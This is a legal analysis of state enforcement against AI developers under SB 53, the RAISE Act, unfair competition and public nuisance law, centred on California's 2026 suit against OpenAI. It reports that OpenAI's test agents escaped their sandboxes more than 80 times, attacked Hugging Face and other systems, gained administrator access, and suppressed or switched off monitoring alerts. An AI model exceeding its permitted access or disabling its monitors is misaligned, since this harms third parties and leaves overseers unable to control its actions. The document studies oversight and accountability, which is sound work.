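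Smaller models can be dangerous, but that was a reason to cover more models, not to give up the power to stop any of them. Newsom then convened a working group, which favored transparency and outside verification. Its advice shaped SB 53, which Senator Wiener wrote around disclosure. SB 53 kept the focus on large models that Newsom had criticized but dropped the shutdown requirement, the ban and the injunction.

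### General law in California

California's Attorney General can still seek an injunction under the Unfair Competition Law, as he has done in his suit against OpenAI. That law lets a court make the orders "necessary to prevent" a banned practice. It treats breaking another law as an unlawful practice, so a violation of SB 53 could support an injunction even though SB 53 does not provide for one. The Unfair Competition Law's remedies add to those in other statutes unless a statute expressly provides otherwise.

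In the hypothetical case, the developer's broken promise to monitor its model could be that violation. If the framework had never mentioned monitoring, the Attorney General would have to rely on another law or make the vaguer claim that the practice was "unfair". In one test for unfairness, California courts have weighed the harm from a practice against its usefulness.

The Attorney General could ask for a preliminary injunction, which applies while the case continues. In *IT Corp. v. County of Imperial* (1983), a dispute over a hazardous waste site, the California Supreme Court made these injunctions easier for public authorities to get. If a statute provides for injunctions and the authority shows that it will probably win, the court presumes that the harm to the public outweighs the harm to the defendant. The defendant can rebut this by showing that it would suffer grave or irreparable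 harm, and the judge then compares the harm to each side. A developer ordered to shut down its main product could easily show grave harm, so the judge would need solid evidence of danger to grant the injunction.

For a permanent injunction, the Attorney General would also have to show that the conduct was likely to continue or happen again. A developer that had restored its monitoring and changed its procedures could argue that neither was likely.

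The order must also fit the violation. A late incident report might justify an order to report on time but would not justify switching off a model. A judge would be more likely to order the hypothetical developer to keep its monitoring on, or to stop running the model whenever the monitoring was off.

In California, conduct can be a public nuisance even if no other statute prohibits it. The Civil Code's definition includes conduct that is harmful to health or interferes with the comfortable enjoyment of property, if it affects a considerable number of people. In *People ex rel. Gallo v. Acuna* (1997), the California Supreme Court held that the interference must be both substantial and unreasonable. It upheld an order barring alleged gang members from appearing together in public in a San Jose neighborhood, although doing so would ordinarily be legal. By analogy, a court could restrict an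 AI model even if its developer had complied with SB 53.

A nuisance that hadn't happened yet would be harder to prove. Evidence that a model had repeatedly broken into other companies' computers would make a much stronger case than a confidential summary reporting that it could. With only the summary, the Attorney General would need to show that the capability was likely to cause harm, probably with expert evidence.

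These older laws have one advantage over the EU's. A California judge can give orders directly to a company based there even if only its own engineers use the model, whereas the Commission may be unable to act on an internal model. Neither a court order nor a Commission request could retrieve published weights.

In California, an appeal generally suspends an order to do something new until the appeal ends, but not an order to stop doing something. A developer that appeals might therefore be able to postpone adding a safeguard but still have to obey an order to stop running the model.

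### General law in New York

Section 63(12) of the Executive Law, which gives New York's Attorney General her subpoena power, also lets her ask a court, on five days' notice, for an injunction against repeated or persistent illegality or even "the continuance of such business activity". A series of RAISE Act violations should count as repeated illegality.

New York's attorney general doesn't have to show irreparable harm to get a permanent injunction. In *People v. Greenberg* (2016), a case against former executives of the insurer AIG, the state's highest court required only a reasonable likelihood of continuing violations, judged from all the circumstances. As in California, a judge would still have to match the order to the illegal conduct.

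Public nuisance looks less promising for her. In 2003 a New York appeals court dismissed the state's nuisance case against gun manufacturers because the link between their sales and later shootings was too remote. An AI developer could make the same argument if a customer misused its model. That argument would be harder to make if the developer's own agents had broken into someone else's network during a test.

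## California's lawsuit against OpenAI

Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 under two of California's older general laws, the Unfair Competition Law (UCL) and public nuisance. Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026) cites a BBC report that this appears to be the first suit by a US state over the Hugging Face intrusion. It is also the first major state case over how a frontier developer runs its safety tests.

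### From disclosure to lawsuit

OpenAI announced the intrusion on 21 July. In a report published on 26 August, it acknowledged that its experimental models had also compromised parts of its own research infrastructure, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The company said it was building more isolated test environments, tightening limits on internet access and adding monitoring. Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets.

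Bonta's office announced a formal investigation in September. He already had some authority over OpenAI because in 2025 he had cleared its restructuring, which put a for-profit company, OpenAI Group, under a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation. According to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), he signed a binding agreement that required security commitments from OpenAI, including an internal committee to review each model's safety. A breach of that agreement might have given him another ground for suing, but press accounts of the lawsuit mention only unfair competition and public nuisance.

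Attorney General Bonta served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena on 30 September. *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) described an investigation of "incidents" involving OpenAI and its models, so he was already looking beyond Hugging Face.

Bonta sued 47 days later. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of answering the subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", some blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the company had engaged constructively with Bonta's office and would continue to do so.

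Bonta could have asked a judge to enforce the subpoena, as the state did when Rocklite ignored one in 1960, but the Rocklite dispute took more than eight months. By suing, he can use the ordinary exchange of evidence between parties, including sworn testimony from employees. But he had to choose his claims before seeing most of the evidence, which may be why the defendants include "Does 1-100", placeholders for people or companies the state might identify later.

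### The unfair competition claim

Under the UCL, Bonta has to prove only one of three things about a practice, that it was unlawful, unfair or fraudulent. The California Attorney General's Office, in *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), accuses OpenAI of having "misled and endangered the public". Misleading the public fits the ban on fraudulent practices, and endangering it fits the ban on unfair ones.

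A practice is fraudulent under the UCL if it is likely to deceive members of the public. The state doesn't have to prove that OpenAI intended to deceive anyone, or that any customer believed its statements or lost money. Bonta's lawyers allege that OpenAI assured the public that its experiments were strictly controlled and constantly overseen, and that its sandboxes were strong enough to hold the models. They also allege that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped and were misusing other people's resources. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later.

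OpenAI has already conceded part of this, admitting after the intrusion that it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). In October, it also reported that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off. Bonta cites this report as well, according to Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026).

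However, a statement is misleading only if it gave a false impression when OpenAI made it. An admission in August or October doesn't prove that an assurance from the previous year was false. The state will need to compare particular assurances with what was happening inside the company at the time, and the records that would show this are the kind the state accuses OpenAI of withholding. A claim of constant oversight could be tested against monitoring logs, but a general promise to take safety seriously would be hard to disprove.

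In their unfairness argument, Bonta's lawyers allege that OpenAI deliberately removes the protections used in its public products when it runs experiments, and that it tested models it knew to be dangerous in a "flawed and exploitable" environment.

If a judge balances harm against usefulness, OpenAI will find it easier to defend removing the protections, because a test of hacking ability reveals little if the model refuses to hack. The state has a better argument about the weak sandbox and the missing oversight, since neither made the test more informative. OpenAI could reply that stronger containment is expensive. Fortune (2026) reported that the company blamed its new safeguards for "great cost and delays to frontier research". But OpenAI has now adopted those safeguards, which suggests it could have afforded them earlier.

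To prove an unlawful practice, the state must show that OpenAI broke another law. California's computer crime statute is an obvious candidate, but it generally punishes people who "knowingly" access a system without permission, and OpenAI says it didn't know. SB 53 and public nuisance law are also candidates, though using public nuisance law would make the two claims overlap.

### The public nuisance claim

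To prove a public nuisance, Bonta must show that OpenAI created or helped create a substantial and unreasonable interference. He blames the way OpenAI tests its models, which his lawyers describe as a continuing threat to any computer connected to the internet. They cite other incidents as evidence. In some, OpenAI's agents allegedly got into code databases and foreign government databases that hold health information. In another, the agents gained administrator-level access to critical systems at OpenAI.

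The closest California precedent may be a case in which ten local governments sued companies that had promoted lead paint for use inside homes. In 2017 a state appeals court held that the companies could be liable, even without owning or controlling the homes, because they had known the paint was dangerous when they promoted it. Bonta's lawyers make a similar point about knowledge, arguing that OpenAI has warned of AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade.

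The comparison is weaker on harm because lead paint was already on the walls of many thousands of California homes. The Hugging Face intrusion ended after about two and a half days, and OpenAI says it didn't affect its own customers' data or services. Bonta has not yet publicly identified a large group of Californians who lost anything. He relies partly on the danger of future attacks on power grids, hospitals, emergency services and banks.

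The state can point to a pattern of incidents to help show that this danger is real. It still has to explain how intrusions on databases and websites show that a power grid is at risk. The models' skill at breaking into networks is part of the explanation, but evidence that OpenAI's present controls would fail again would be more persuasive.

If Bonta wins, the court can order OpenAI to abate the nuisance, meaning to remove its cause. The order would probably cover how OpenAI isolates and monitors its tests, and the court might also appoint an outside monitor. A ban on testing would be hard to justify, since a company that stopped testing for dangerous abilities could release a model without knowing it had them.

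Abatement can also be expensive. The trial judge in the lead paint case ordered three companies to pay $1.15 billion into a fund for removing the paint. After the appeals court narrowed the order, the companies settled in 2019 for $305 million. Bonta's lawyers argue that the public shouldn't pay to protect itself from OpenAI's experiments. That argument could support a similar fund, but the published accounts of the suit don't mention a request for one.

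### Why SB 53 is not one of the claims

Bonta doesn't appear to have sued under SB 53 itself or to be seeking its penalties. The first page of the complaint cites the UCL and the Civil Code section that lets public officials abate a nuisance, but not section 22757.15 of the Business and Professions Code, which sets SB 53's penalties. News reports on the suit also describe only the UCL and nuisance claims.

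SB 53 could still matter in the lawsuit, because violating it could make a practice "unlawful". The accusation closest to an SB 53 violation is that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies". This describes a violation if those policies include the framework that SB 53 required OpenAI to publish, but not if they are only engineering rules. According to NPR, the state also accuses OpenAI of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety. SB 53 protects some employees who do so, so this might be another unlawful act.

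The choice makes sense given how SB 53 works. OES had already told legislators that the intrusion didn't have to be reported, so a claim that OpenAI should have filed a report would have put one state agency in conflict with another. A claim that OpenAI broke its framework would need proof of what happened inside the company. A claim over false statements would have to overcome SB 53's good-faith exception, which the UCL doesn't have.

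Remedies probably mattered as much, since SB 53 provides only for a penalty, while Bonta wants the court to change how OpenAI works. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'* (Barmann, 2026) quotes the rule he wants to enforce, which SB 53 doesn't contain: "don't build or test things that can hurt people without proper safeguards."

None of this explains why he left SB 53 out completely, since he can seek the UCL's remedies on top of those in other laws. He may have lacked the evidence in November. He could ask to add an SB 53 claim later, but if the general one-year limit on penalty suits applies, he has only until July 2027 to sue over the events of July 2026.

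OpenAI may use SB 53 as a defense. In *Cel-Tech v. Los Angeles Cellular*, a 1999 case about cell phone prices, the California Supreme Court held that plaintiffs can't use the UCL to attack conduct that the legislature has clearly permitted. OpenAI could argue that legislators considered loss of control when they wrote SB 53 and chose to act only when someone is hurt. This argument seems weak because SB 53 sets out which incidents a developer must report, and a narrow reporting rule doesn't permit careless model testing. SB 53 also states that its duties add to those in other laws.

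The suit is poor evidence that SB 53's confidential filings work, because nothing on the public record suggests that a filing prompted it. Bonta's lawyers drew on OpenAI's own publications, findings by outside researchers and what OpenAI told his office. If the law defined a critical safety incident more broadly, OpenAI would have had to file a report within 15 days, and the state would have had a simple claim if it did not.

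The suit doesn't test SB 53's other duties either. A strong framework case, such as one over the risk tiers that OpenAI allegedly failed to assign, would raise questions that a ruling on Hugging Face wouldn't answer. The ruling also wouldn't settle how to count violations of SB 53. However, if Bonta wins on unfairness or nuisance, large developers in California will have a duty to test their models carefully, whatever their frameworks promise. If he loses because the harm was too slight or too remote, legislators will have a clear reason to write that duty into SB 53.

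### The arithmetic of the penalties

Bonta is asking for up to $2,500 for each UCL violation by each defendant, according to Xinhua. SB 53's maximum penalty is 400 times that amount. The total depends almost entirely on what counts as a violation.

OpenAI admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. If a judge counted 80 incidents as one violation each and held both the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group liable for all of them, the maximum penalty would be $400,000 (80 × 2 × $2,500), less than half the maximum for a single violation of SB 53.

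| What counts as a violation | Number | Maximum for two defendants |
|---|---|---|
| The Hugging Face intrusion, once | 1 | $5,000 |
| Each incident that OpenAI had disclosed publicly | 27 | $135,000 |
| Each incident that OpenAI admitted to the state | 80 | $400,000 |
| Each agent that took part in the Hugging Face attack | About 700 | $3.5 million |
| Each person who received a misleading safety statement (assuming 100,000 people) | 100,000 | $500 million |

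The first four ways of counting violations measure unsafe testing, while the last measures deception and has the best support in earlier cases. California's courts counted one violation per listener in the Jayhill encyclopedia case. In 2022 a state appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, under the UCL and a companion law on false advertising. The trial judge had set the penalty at $1,250 per misleading communication. Counting by agent has no obvious precedent, and it would make the penalty depend on how many copies of a model OpenAI was running.

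To establish a large number of violations, the state would need to prove how many people received a statement likely to deceive them. Johnson & Johnson had sent brochures and sales material about its implants to doctors and patients. Far fewer people probably read a technical document about OpenAI's test environments than use ChatGPT, so the state couldn't count every ChatGPT user in California.

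The figure could also fall. The Foundation might argue that it didn't run the tests, which would halve each total in the table if the judge agreed. Some of the 80 incidents may have been trivial, such as an agent contacting a website it shouldn't have without doing damage. The judge can set any amount up to the maximum and may consider the defendant's wealth and how serious, persistent and willful the conduct was, although SB 53 mentions only severity.

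Bonta also wants OpenAI to return money it obtained improperly and to surrender profits from the alleged violations. The returned money, or restitution, would go to the people who paid it, but few subscribers could show that they chose ChatGPT because of what OpenAI said about its sandboxes. Recovering profits is more promising because no customer has to show a loss. Since 2024, California law has let the Attorney General seek profits in UCL cases, although private plaintiffs generally can't. The sum would be hard to calculate because OpenAI earns nothing directly from a test. The state might argue that OpenAI profited by releasing models sooner than it could have with proper safeguards, but it would then have to estimate how much sooner.

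The title of the complaint lists abatement, an injunction, civil penalties and other equitable relief. NPR and Barmann report that the state wants "monetary damages", but this seems to be loose wording, since the title doesn't list damages and the UCL doesn't provide for them.

On these figures, the court's orders could matter more to OpenAI than the penalties. The penalties would be trivial for a company of its size unless the judge counts violations by person rather than by incident. A court-ordered change to OpenAI's testing, enforceable through contempt of court, could slow its research for years.

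### OpenAI's defense

OpenAI has publicly replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. Anthropic and Meta have said that their own systems broke into places they shouldn't have. But prosecutors don't have to sue every offender at once, and a company that says the whole industry knew about a danger will find it harder to argue that an accident was unforeseeable.

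The comparison might help OpenAI more on the question of what is reasonable. According to *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026), the evaluator METR told Congress that many frontier companies rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor models during tests, or on instructions in prompts. If OpenAI's precautions were typical, a judge may hesitate to call them unfair. But courts don't treat common practice as proof of reasonable care, since a whole industry can be careless.

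Pusateri also pointed out that since July OpenAI has published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for spotting agents that depart from the company's instructions or goals. These steps could help OpenAI resist an injunction because they suggest the conduct won't recur. They would do little to prevent penalties because they don't excuse past conduct.

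The October report on agents that could disable monitoring complicates this argument because OpenAI published it after announcing its new safeguards. Bonta can cite it as proof that the problem continues, while OpenAI can cite it as proof that the company now catches and admits such behavior. The correct reading depends on when the agents did this and whether the new controls were already in place.

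The court doesn't appear to have made any significant ruling by early December. A defendant in California normally has 30 days after receiving a complaint to respond, so OpenAI's first formal response may not be due until mid-December or later. OpenAI could first ask the judge to dismiss the claims by arguing that they fail even if every alleged fact is true. The nuisance claim looks more vulnerable to that argument than the deception claim, because it extends an old doctrine further.

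If the case reaches trial, a judge will probably decide it without a jury. The California Supreme Court held in 2020 that defendants have no right to a jury when the state seeks UCL penalties, and judges also decide whether to order abatement. The parties may settle first. A settlement could include detailed testing rules that neither SB 53 nor any court has imposed, but it would leave the legal questions open. In his newsletter of 22 November, Bonta gave no sign of settling and wrote that OpenAI had "put growth and speed ahead of safety" (The News International, *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026).

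### Other cases and inquiries

Other states are also pressing OpenAI over the intrusion. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office announced in *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* that it had joined a group of attorneys general who contend that the company failed to test and deploy its technology responsibly. The coalition's demand isn't a lawsuit, but its members can share what they learn and sue later under their own states' consumer laws.

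At least eight states had already sued OpenAI when Bonta did, mostly over harm to ChatGPT users. Florida's suit of 1 June makes consumer protection, public nuisance, negligence and strict liability claims, and also names chief executive Sam Altman as a defendant. It seeks up to $10,000 per violation, four times California's figure, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). Florida's case is more conventional than California's because it can point to identifiable users who were harmed.

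Four days before Bonta sued, a group of nonprofits brought their own UCL case in the same San Francisco court. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI companies as defendants. The nonprofits rely partly on the same intrusion and seek an injunction. Unlike Bonta, they must show that they themselves lost money or property, a requirement for private UCL plaintiffs since 2004, and they can't collect civil penalties.

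If the nonprofits clear that hurdle, their case might bring SB 53 to a judge sooner than Bonta's does. Only the Attorney General can seek SB 53's penalties, but California courts have generally let private plaintiffs base UCL claims on laws they couldn't enforce directly. A nonprofit could argue that a developer's breach of its own framework was an unlawful business practice, and ask for an order to stop it.

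## What a state enforcement case makes public

A fact a developer reports in confidence to OES or New York's DFS office normally stays there. The Attorney General can make it public by suing, but different rules govern the filing, the investigation, the complaint, the evidence the two sides exchange, and the settlement or judgment. The public might learn at any of these points, or never, that the hypothetical developer ran its model for three weeks without monitoring.

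### What the records exemptions cover

The California Public Records Act and New York's Freedom of Information Law let anyone ask a state or local agency for its records. SB 53 and the RAISE Act exempt certain documents from these laws.

| Document | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Critical safety incident report | Exempt | Exempt |
| Summary of internal-use risk assessments | Exempt | Probably exempt, despite the wrong section number in the clause |
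| Employee's report to the Attorney General | Exempt | No specific exemption |
| Unredacted frontier AI framework | No specific exemption; the developer keeps it | No specific exemption; the developer keeps it unless the DFS office requires a copy |
| Full internal-use risk assessment | No specific exemption; the developer keeps it | No specific exemption; the developer keeps it |

Under the California constitution, courts must read limits on public access narrowly. If the Attorney General obtained an unredacted framework by subpoena, he would need an exemption other than SB 53's to withhold it. Similarly, if New York's office made a rule requiring developers to send it their frameworks, it could withhold them only under the Freedom of Information Law's general exemptions, which cover trade secrets, threats to life or safety, and the security of computer systems.

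An exemption from the Public Records Act lets an agency refuse a request, but the agency may generally still release the record unless another law prohibits it. If it does, it usually loses the right to withhold that record from anyone else. OES has little reason to release an exempt record. The exemption also doesn't stop a developer from publishing its own report.

SB 53 also lets OES send incident reports to the Legislature, whose records fall under a separate law, the Legislative Open Records Act. SB 53's exemption doesn't mention that act, but the act has its own exemptions, so a journalist would probably still fail to get the reports. A legislator could, however, describe them at a hearing.

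### Whether an exempt filing can be evidence

The exemptions govern how agencies respond to requests from the public. They don't make the documents inadmissible or prevent the Attorney General from using them in a lawsuit. The Public Records Act expressly preserves litigants' rights to obtain evidence, and a California appeals court confirmed in *Marylander v. Superior Court* (2000) that an exemption under the act is not a privilege against producing documents in a case. New York's highest court also treated public records requests and discovery in litigation as separate systems in *Farbman v. New York City Health and Hospitals Corporation* (1984).

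OES could also resist disclosure under California's Evidence Code, which gives public bodies a privilege over information they received in confidence. The privilege is absolute if a statute forbids disclosure. Otherwise, a judge weighs the need for secrecy against the needs of the case. SB 53 exempts the filings from public records requests but doesn't forbid their release, so a judge would probably have to weigh the two. New York courts recognize a similar privilege where disclosure would harm the public interest.

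These privileges belong to the government. If OES refused to release the companies' filings to the nonprofits that sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others in November, the nonprofits could demand the same documents from the companies. A developer couldn't refuse on the ground that OES treats its copy as confidential. It could claim that a document contained trade secrets, but judges usually respond to that claim by limiting who may read the document.

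### Secrecy during the investigation

California's Attorney General investigates under a stricter confidentiality rule than OES does. Section 11183 of the Government Code makes it a misdemeanor for an investigating officer to reveal confidential business information obtained through a subpoena or written questions. A convicted officer is also disqualified from acting for the department. Exceptions cover testimony, sharing evidence with other prosecutors and presenting it to a court.

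If the Attorney General subpoenaed the hypothetical developer's monitoring logs, his staff could describe the three missing weeks in a complaint but couldn't hold a press conference about them. This gives the state some bargaining power, since a developer that wants to keep a fact private has a reason to settle before the state files anything.

Section 11183 protects business information but doesn't require the Attorney General to keep the investigation itself secret. Bonta announced the OpenAI investigation and the subpoena, and the California Attorney General's Office said it was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with state law. The public knew the subject of the inquiry six weeks before the suit, but not what OpenAI had answered.

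New York's section 63(12) doesn't appear to contain a matching offense, although the subdivision of section 63 on inquiries directed by the governor does. A company subpoenaed by New York's Attorney General may therefore want a written confidentiality agreement before it hands anything over.

The public could request the investigators' files, but both states exempt these from disclosure too. California's exemption names the Attorney General, the Department of Justice and OES, so it could also cover an OES inquiry into a filing. In *Williams v. Superior Court* (1993), which concerned a newspaper's request for records about sheriff's deputies, the California Supreme Court held that the exemption for investigative files doesn't end when the investigation does. If the Attorney General looked into the missing monitoring and decided not to sue, he could keep the file confidential indefinitely.

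New York's exemption weakens over time. It covers law enforcement records whose release would interfere with an investigation or a court case. The state's highest court explained in *Lesher v. Hynes* (2012) that this reason for withholding records generally disappears once the investigation and any resulting case are over. Someone could then request the file on the hypothetical developer, although the trade-secret exemption would remain.

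Companies can contest the release of their confidential information in both states. In New York, a business can mark material as a trade secret when it submits it to a state agency, and the agency must warn the business before releasing it. California has no equally general procedure, but a 2012 appeals court decision, *Marken v. Santa Monica-Malibu Unified School District*, allowed people to sue an agency to stop it from releasing confidential records about them.

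### What Bonta's complaint revealed

A complaint is normally public as soon as the court files it. The state can include evidence from its investigation, and at this stage it only has to allege facts, not prove them.

The California Attorney General's complaint against OpenAI draws on the investigation to allege, in its fifth paragraph, that OpenAI admitted it had "lost control of its autonomous AI agents over 80 times during testing". The press release gives the number as "at least 80", according to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026). Attorney General Bonta called the intrusion "only one of 80 known incidents" in a statement quoted in J News Network's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing controls* (2026). "More than 80" is the safest figure to cite because it matches the complaint.

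The other figure in the comparison, 27, is less certain. According to Xinhua, the state alleges in its complaint that OpenAI had publicly disclosed 27 such incidents, but the complaint's introduction, where the state gives the figure of 80, doesn't mention 27. According to The Stochastic Parrot's *California's OpenAI Lawsuit* (2026), a machine-written comparison of news coverage, the news site NOTUS described the 27 as public admissions about misaligned models. Misalignment is a broad term for AI behavior that departs from what people intended, and it doesn't always involve a model escaping control.

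OpenAI had recently begun publishing reports in that broad category. Under *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published on 16 September, it voluntarily discloses "unexpected or concerning model behavior". It released six reports that day (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). If the 27 include reports like these, the two figures measure slightly different things.

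Subtracting 27 from 80 suggests that OpenAI kept at least 53 incidents from the public, assuming each public disclosure described exactly one loss of control. The number would be higher if some of the 27 disclosures were about other kinds of misbehavior, and lower if any of them covered more than one loss of control. The state's allegation that OpenAI told the public much less than it told investigators probably holds either way, but a judge would need a list of the incidents to measure the difference.

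The complaint's introduction doesn't contain that list, and Bonta's lawyers allege that OpenAI refused to give them detailed information about all the incidents it knew of. The public therefore knows the total number of incidents, but not the dates, models or victims for most of them. An agent that briefly reached a forbidden website and an agent that stole passwords could each count as one incident.

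### How the state learned about the 80 incidents

The state's lawyers say OpenAI admitted the figure to the Attorney General's office, but their introduction doesn't specify whether it did so in a formal subpoena response, a letter or a meeting. They say OpenAI handed over public material and redacted messages, which would not obviously include a total it hadn't published. The company may have given the number informally, perhaps while negotiating over what else it had to produce.

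An SB 53 filing is an unlikely source because those filings go to OES. OpenAI's internal-use summaries could have mentioned some of the incidents, but the state doesn't cite those summaries.

Section 11183 covers subpoenaed documents and answers to written questions, so it may not apply to something OpenAI volunteered in a meeting. Even if it does apply, the state could put the number in a court document, because the section exempts evidence presented to a court.

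If OES did pass an incident report to the Attorney General, he could probably quote it in a complaint too. SB 53 calls for caution in passing reports on but doesn't bar their use in court. Quoting one paragraph wouldn't oblige OES to release the rest, because under the Public Records Act, disclosing a record through legal proceedings doesn't waive the exemption.

The introduction to the OpenAI complaint has no redactions. By contrast, when California and other states sued Meta in federal court in October 2023 over harm to children on its platforms, the public copy of their complaint was heavily redacted. About a month later the states released a fuller version, which revealed that Meta had received more than 1.1 million reports of children under 13 on Instagram since early 2019 and had disabled only a fraction of the accounts.

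The state says OpenAI blacked out parts of its messages before handing them over, so Bonta's lawyers can't read or publish those parts. A court or the parties can lift redactions in a complaint within weeks, as happened with the Meta complaint. But to get the hidden parts of OpenAI's messages, the state must first persuade a judge to order the company to produce them.

The state did publish a lot of detail about the intrusion. According to Headwaters Wire, the complaint describes about 1,200 agents using a message board, roughly 700 of which went on to attack Hugging Face, taking some 17,600 hostile actions. OpenAI and outside researchers had already reported on the attack, so these figures don't necessarily come from confidential evidence. The complaint also describes a pause, from 25 September to 1 October, in training OpenAI's most capable models.

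Publishing a number doesn't ensure that people understand it. The Stochastic Parrot compared reports from 14 news outlets and found counts ranging from two agents to about 700, and durations from two to seven days. Some of the gap in agent counts comes from counting different things, since two AI models can run hundreds of agents.

OpenAI's spokesperson responded to the suit partly by pointing to the company's openness, including its published reports and, according to J News Network, its notices to the affected organizations. Vinyas (2026), writing in *Vinyas's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, argued that if OpenAI had stonewalled the investigation, its public statements about transparency would be hard to believe. But a company may sincerely publish incidents it has investigated while its lawyers resist handing over a complete list. Even so, a company that chooses which incidents to disclose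 also controls how serious the overall problem looks.

### Protective orders

Discovery, in which the two sides exchange evidence, should produce far more than the subpoena did, possibly including OpenAI's records of each loss of control. Very little of it will be public at first, because the parties don't file most of it with the court.

Judges also commonly issue protective orders that limit who may see sensitive material and what they may do with it. In *Seattle Times v. Rhinehart* (1984), the leader of a religious group sued a newspaper for defamation, and the newspaper obtained information about the group's donors through discovery. The US Supreme Court upheld an order that barred the newspaper from publishing that information. A protective order against the Attorney General could likewise bar him from releasing OpenAI's incident logs, even if he thought the public needed to see them.

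California's Evidence Code also lets an owner refuse to disclose a trade secret unless the refusal would tend to conceal fraud or otherwise work an injustice. Courts have interpreted this as a balancing test. The company must show that the information is a trade secret, the other side must show that it reasonably needs the information to prove its case, and the judge considers whether restrictions on disclosure would protect the company well enough. In a case about unsafe testing, the state clearly needs the monitoring records, so OpenAI would probably have to produce them under restrictions.

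### When evidence becomes a court record

California courts presume that the public can see evidence once a party uses it at trial or files it to support a motion that could decide part of the case.

That presumption comes from *NBC Subsidiary (KNBC-TV) v. Superior Court* (1999). During the trial of Sondra Locke's suit against Clint Eastwood, the judge closed the courtroom whenever the jury was absent, to keep jurors from learning through the news what was said without them. News organizations challenged the order, and the California Supreme Court held that the public has a constitutional right to attend civil trials and that a judge must give notice, hold a hearing and make specific findings before closing one.

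California's court rules apply the same test to documents. Under rule 2.550, a judge may seal a record only after finding facts that establish:

- an overriding interest that outweighs the right of public access and supports sealing;
- a substantial probability that disclosure would harm that interest;
- a sealing order that is narrowly tailored; and
- no less restrictive way to protect the interest.

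Rule 2.551 adds that a judge can't seal a record just because both sides agree. It also lets a party file material its opponent marked as confidential by filing a redacted version publicly, giving the court the full version and notifying the opponent. If the state did this with OpenAI's material, for example, OpenAI would have ten days to ask the judge to seal it. If OpenAI missed the deadline and got no extension, the full version would become public. A company therefore has to defend its redactions one document at a time, which can be expensive in a case with thousands of exhibits.

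The judge would probably seal a description of how the hypothetical developer's model breaks into well-defended networks. The description could help criminals, so sealing it should meet the test. The judge would probably not seal the fact that the model ran for three weeks without monitoring. That fact is embarrassing, but a competitor or criminal could do little with it once the monitoring was back on. If one document contained both facts, the judge could publish it with only the method blacked out.

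A company also has to prove that the documents it wants to keep sealed contain trade secrets. In *In re Providian Credit Card Cases* (2002), an appeals court upheld an order unsealing a credit card company's internal documents because the company hadn't shown that they deserved protection as trade secrets. An executive's general statements about competitive harm are unlikely to be enough.

SB 53's exemption wouldn't settle whether a court should seal an incident report. The sealing test doesn't apply to records that the law requires courts to keep confidential, and a developer might argue that an incident report is one of them. But the exemption refers only to the Public Records Act, which doesn't govern court records. The developer would have a stronger argument if it explained how disclosing this particular report would endanger public safety or cybersecurity, which the exemption is meant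 to protect.

The presumption of public access in the California rules doesn't cover discovery motions or the documents filed with them, which could matter a great deal in the OpenAI case. If OpenAI refuses to hand over details of the 80 incidents and Bonta asks the judge to compel it, the judge may read those details long before the public does. The presumption would cover them only if the state later relied on them in another kind of motion or at trial.

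New York's sealing rule has no such exception and covers everything the parties file with the clerk. Under rule 216.1, a judge must make a written finding of "good cause" to seal a record and must consider the interests of the public as well as the parties. This sounds easier to satisfy than California's test, but New York's appeals courts have narrowed the difference. In *Mancheski v. Gabelli Group Capital Partners* (2007), one required a party to show that public access would probably harm a compelling interest. Unfiled documents remain subject to protective orders, as in California.

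A trial usually reveals the most, even if the state loses. In 2018 New York's Attorney General sued ExxonMobil, alleging that it told investors it planned its business using one set of future carbon costs while using lower ones internally. The company replied that the figures measured different things. The 2019 trial brought its internal planning documents and executives' explanations into open court, and the judge then ruled for ExxonMobil. OpenAI could make a similar argument about the 27 and the 80, and if the case went to trial, its engineers would probably have to explain in public how they counted.

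### What settlements reveal

Many state enforcement cases never get that far. If OpenAI settled before any important ruling, much of the evidence could stay in the state's files, because California's disclosure exemption for investigations has no end date. The published settlement would then be the main official account of what happened.

California usually ends consumer cases of this kind with a judgment that both sides agree to and a judge approves. These judgments mostly list what the company must do and pay, often with a clause denying any admission of wrongdoing, so readers have to go to the complaint or press release for the facts. For example, the California Attorney General's *Consumer Protection* page includes a 7 May 2026 announcement of a settlement with Aspen Dental over false advertising and the corporate practice of dentistry. The announcement opens with $2 million in penalties,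 $300,000 in restitution and court-ordered changes described there as the first of their kind in the state.

Some announcements describe the misconduct itself. In a case against the mortgage servicer SPS, the California Attorney General's Office listed findings, including that SPS had failed to give homeowners adequate information about pausing their payments during the COVID-19 pandemic. It also credited two advocacy groups for information that helped the investigation. A similar announcement of a settlement with OpenAI might include a finding that the company had failed to monitor its agents, but not date or describe any incident.

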